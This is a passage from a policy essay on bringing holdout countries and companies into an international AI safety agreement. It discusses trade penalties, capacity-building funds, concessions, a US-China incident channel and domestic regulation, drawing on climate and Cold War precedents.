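Governments and companies that refuse to sign an AI agreement can still benefit from much of the safety its members provide. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus modelled this problem for climate agreements. He found that only small groups with weak policies held together without penalties for outsiders, but that modest tariffs on outsiders could sustain a large group. The Montreal Protocol similarly penalised outsiders by banning trade with them in ozone-depleting chemicals.

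If joining an AI agreement would cost a country $3 billion and bring it only $1 billion in added safety, the country refuses. If members then cut it off from trade worth $4 billion, refusing costs it more than joining. Macron's idea of making market access depend on the Paris principles could put the same pressure on a company that needs European customers.

Members that cut off trade with a holdout lose that trade too, and a large holdout can retaliate. If it could impose $10 billion of losses on them, they would probably back down. The benefit of membership also has to be dependable, because a country has less reason to accept duties in exchange for access that its supplier may withdraw. Many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

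#### Pay for the signature

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could help countries that are willing to sign but cannot afford to comply. These countries are the easiest holdouts to satisfy, although donors have to keep paying.

Concessions can also reward refusal. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. The European Union backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization in May 2004, and Russia ratified that November. Its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy, so it had to cut almost nothing. The treaty survived, but later holdouts could see that Russia had gained by waiting.

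A convener can offer better terms to early joiners and write entry rules that do not depend on any one country. Money is unlikely to persuade the United States, whose stated objection is to the UN's authority. China might sign in exchange for better access to chips, but Washington would have to agree to that access.

#### Talk about one kind of incident

Rivals can sometimes cooperate on a danger they both fear. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from colliding. Naval officers met every year to review incidents, and the agreement lasted through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

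Washington and Beijing have begun something similar for AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to continue a dialogue and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. CBS News described it as an agreement to set up a safety channel, which is a larger step. Besides incidents with open-weight models, the experts in July suggested starting with AI risks to the financial system.

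These talks cost little and need no legislature's approval, but they don't limit what either side builds. A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the US defence secretary. The two governments should name the officials on duty, set a deadline for replies and rehearse using the channel. If a year passes without an exercise or notification, the channel is probably only for show.

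#### Pass laws at home

A government can regulate companies in its own market without waiting for anyone else to sign. The EU's AI Act applies to Meta even though Meta refused to sign the code of practice, and SB 53 covers developers in California regardless of the US federal government's position on global governance. A company also gains little by refusing to sign an international text if it already has the same duties under domestic law.

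A country that passes its own law faces a political fight and may lose some investment. Its companies may delay releasing products there or move their riskiest work elsewhere, and small countries have less power to stop them than the EU or California. Different governments' laws can also conflict, so governments should use the same definitions and accept each other's test results where they can. Domestic law has the least effect on a foreign government's own systems. European and Californian regulators cannot inspect a Chinese military model unless Beijing signs an agreement that allows it.
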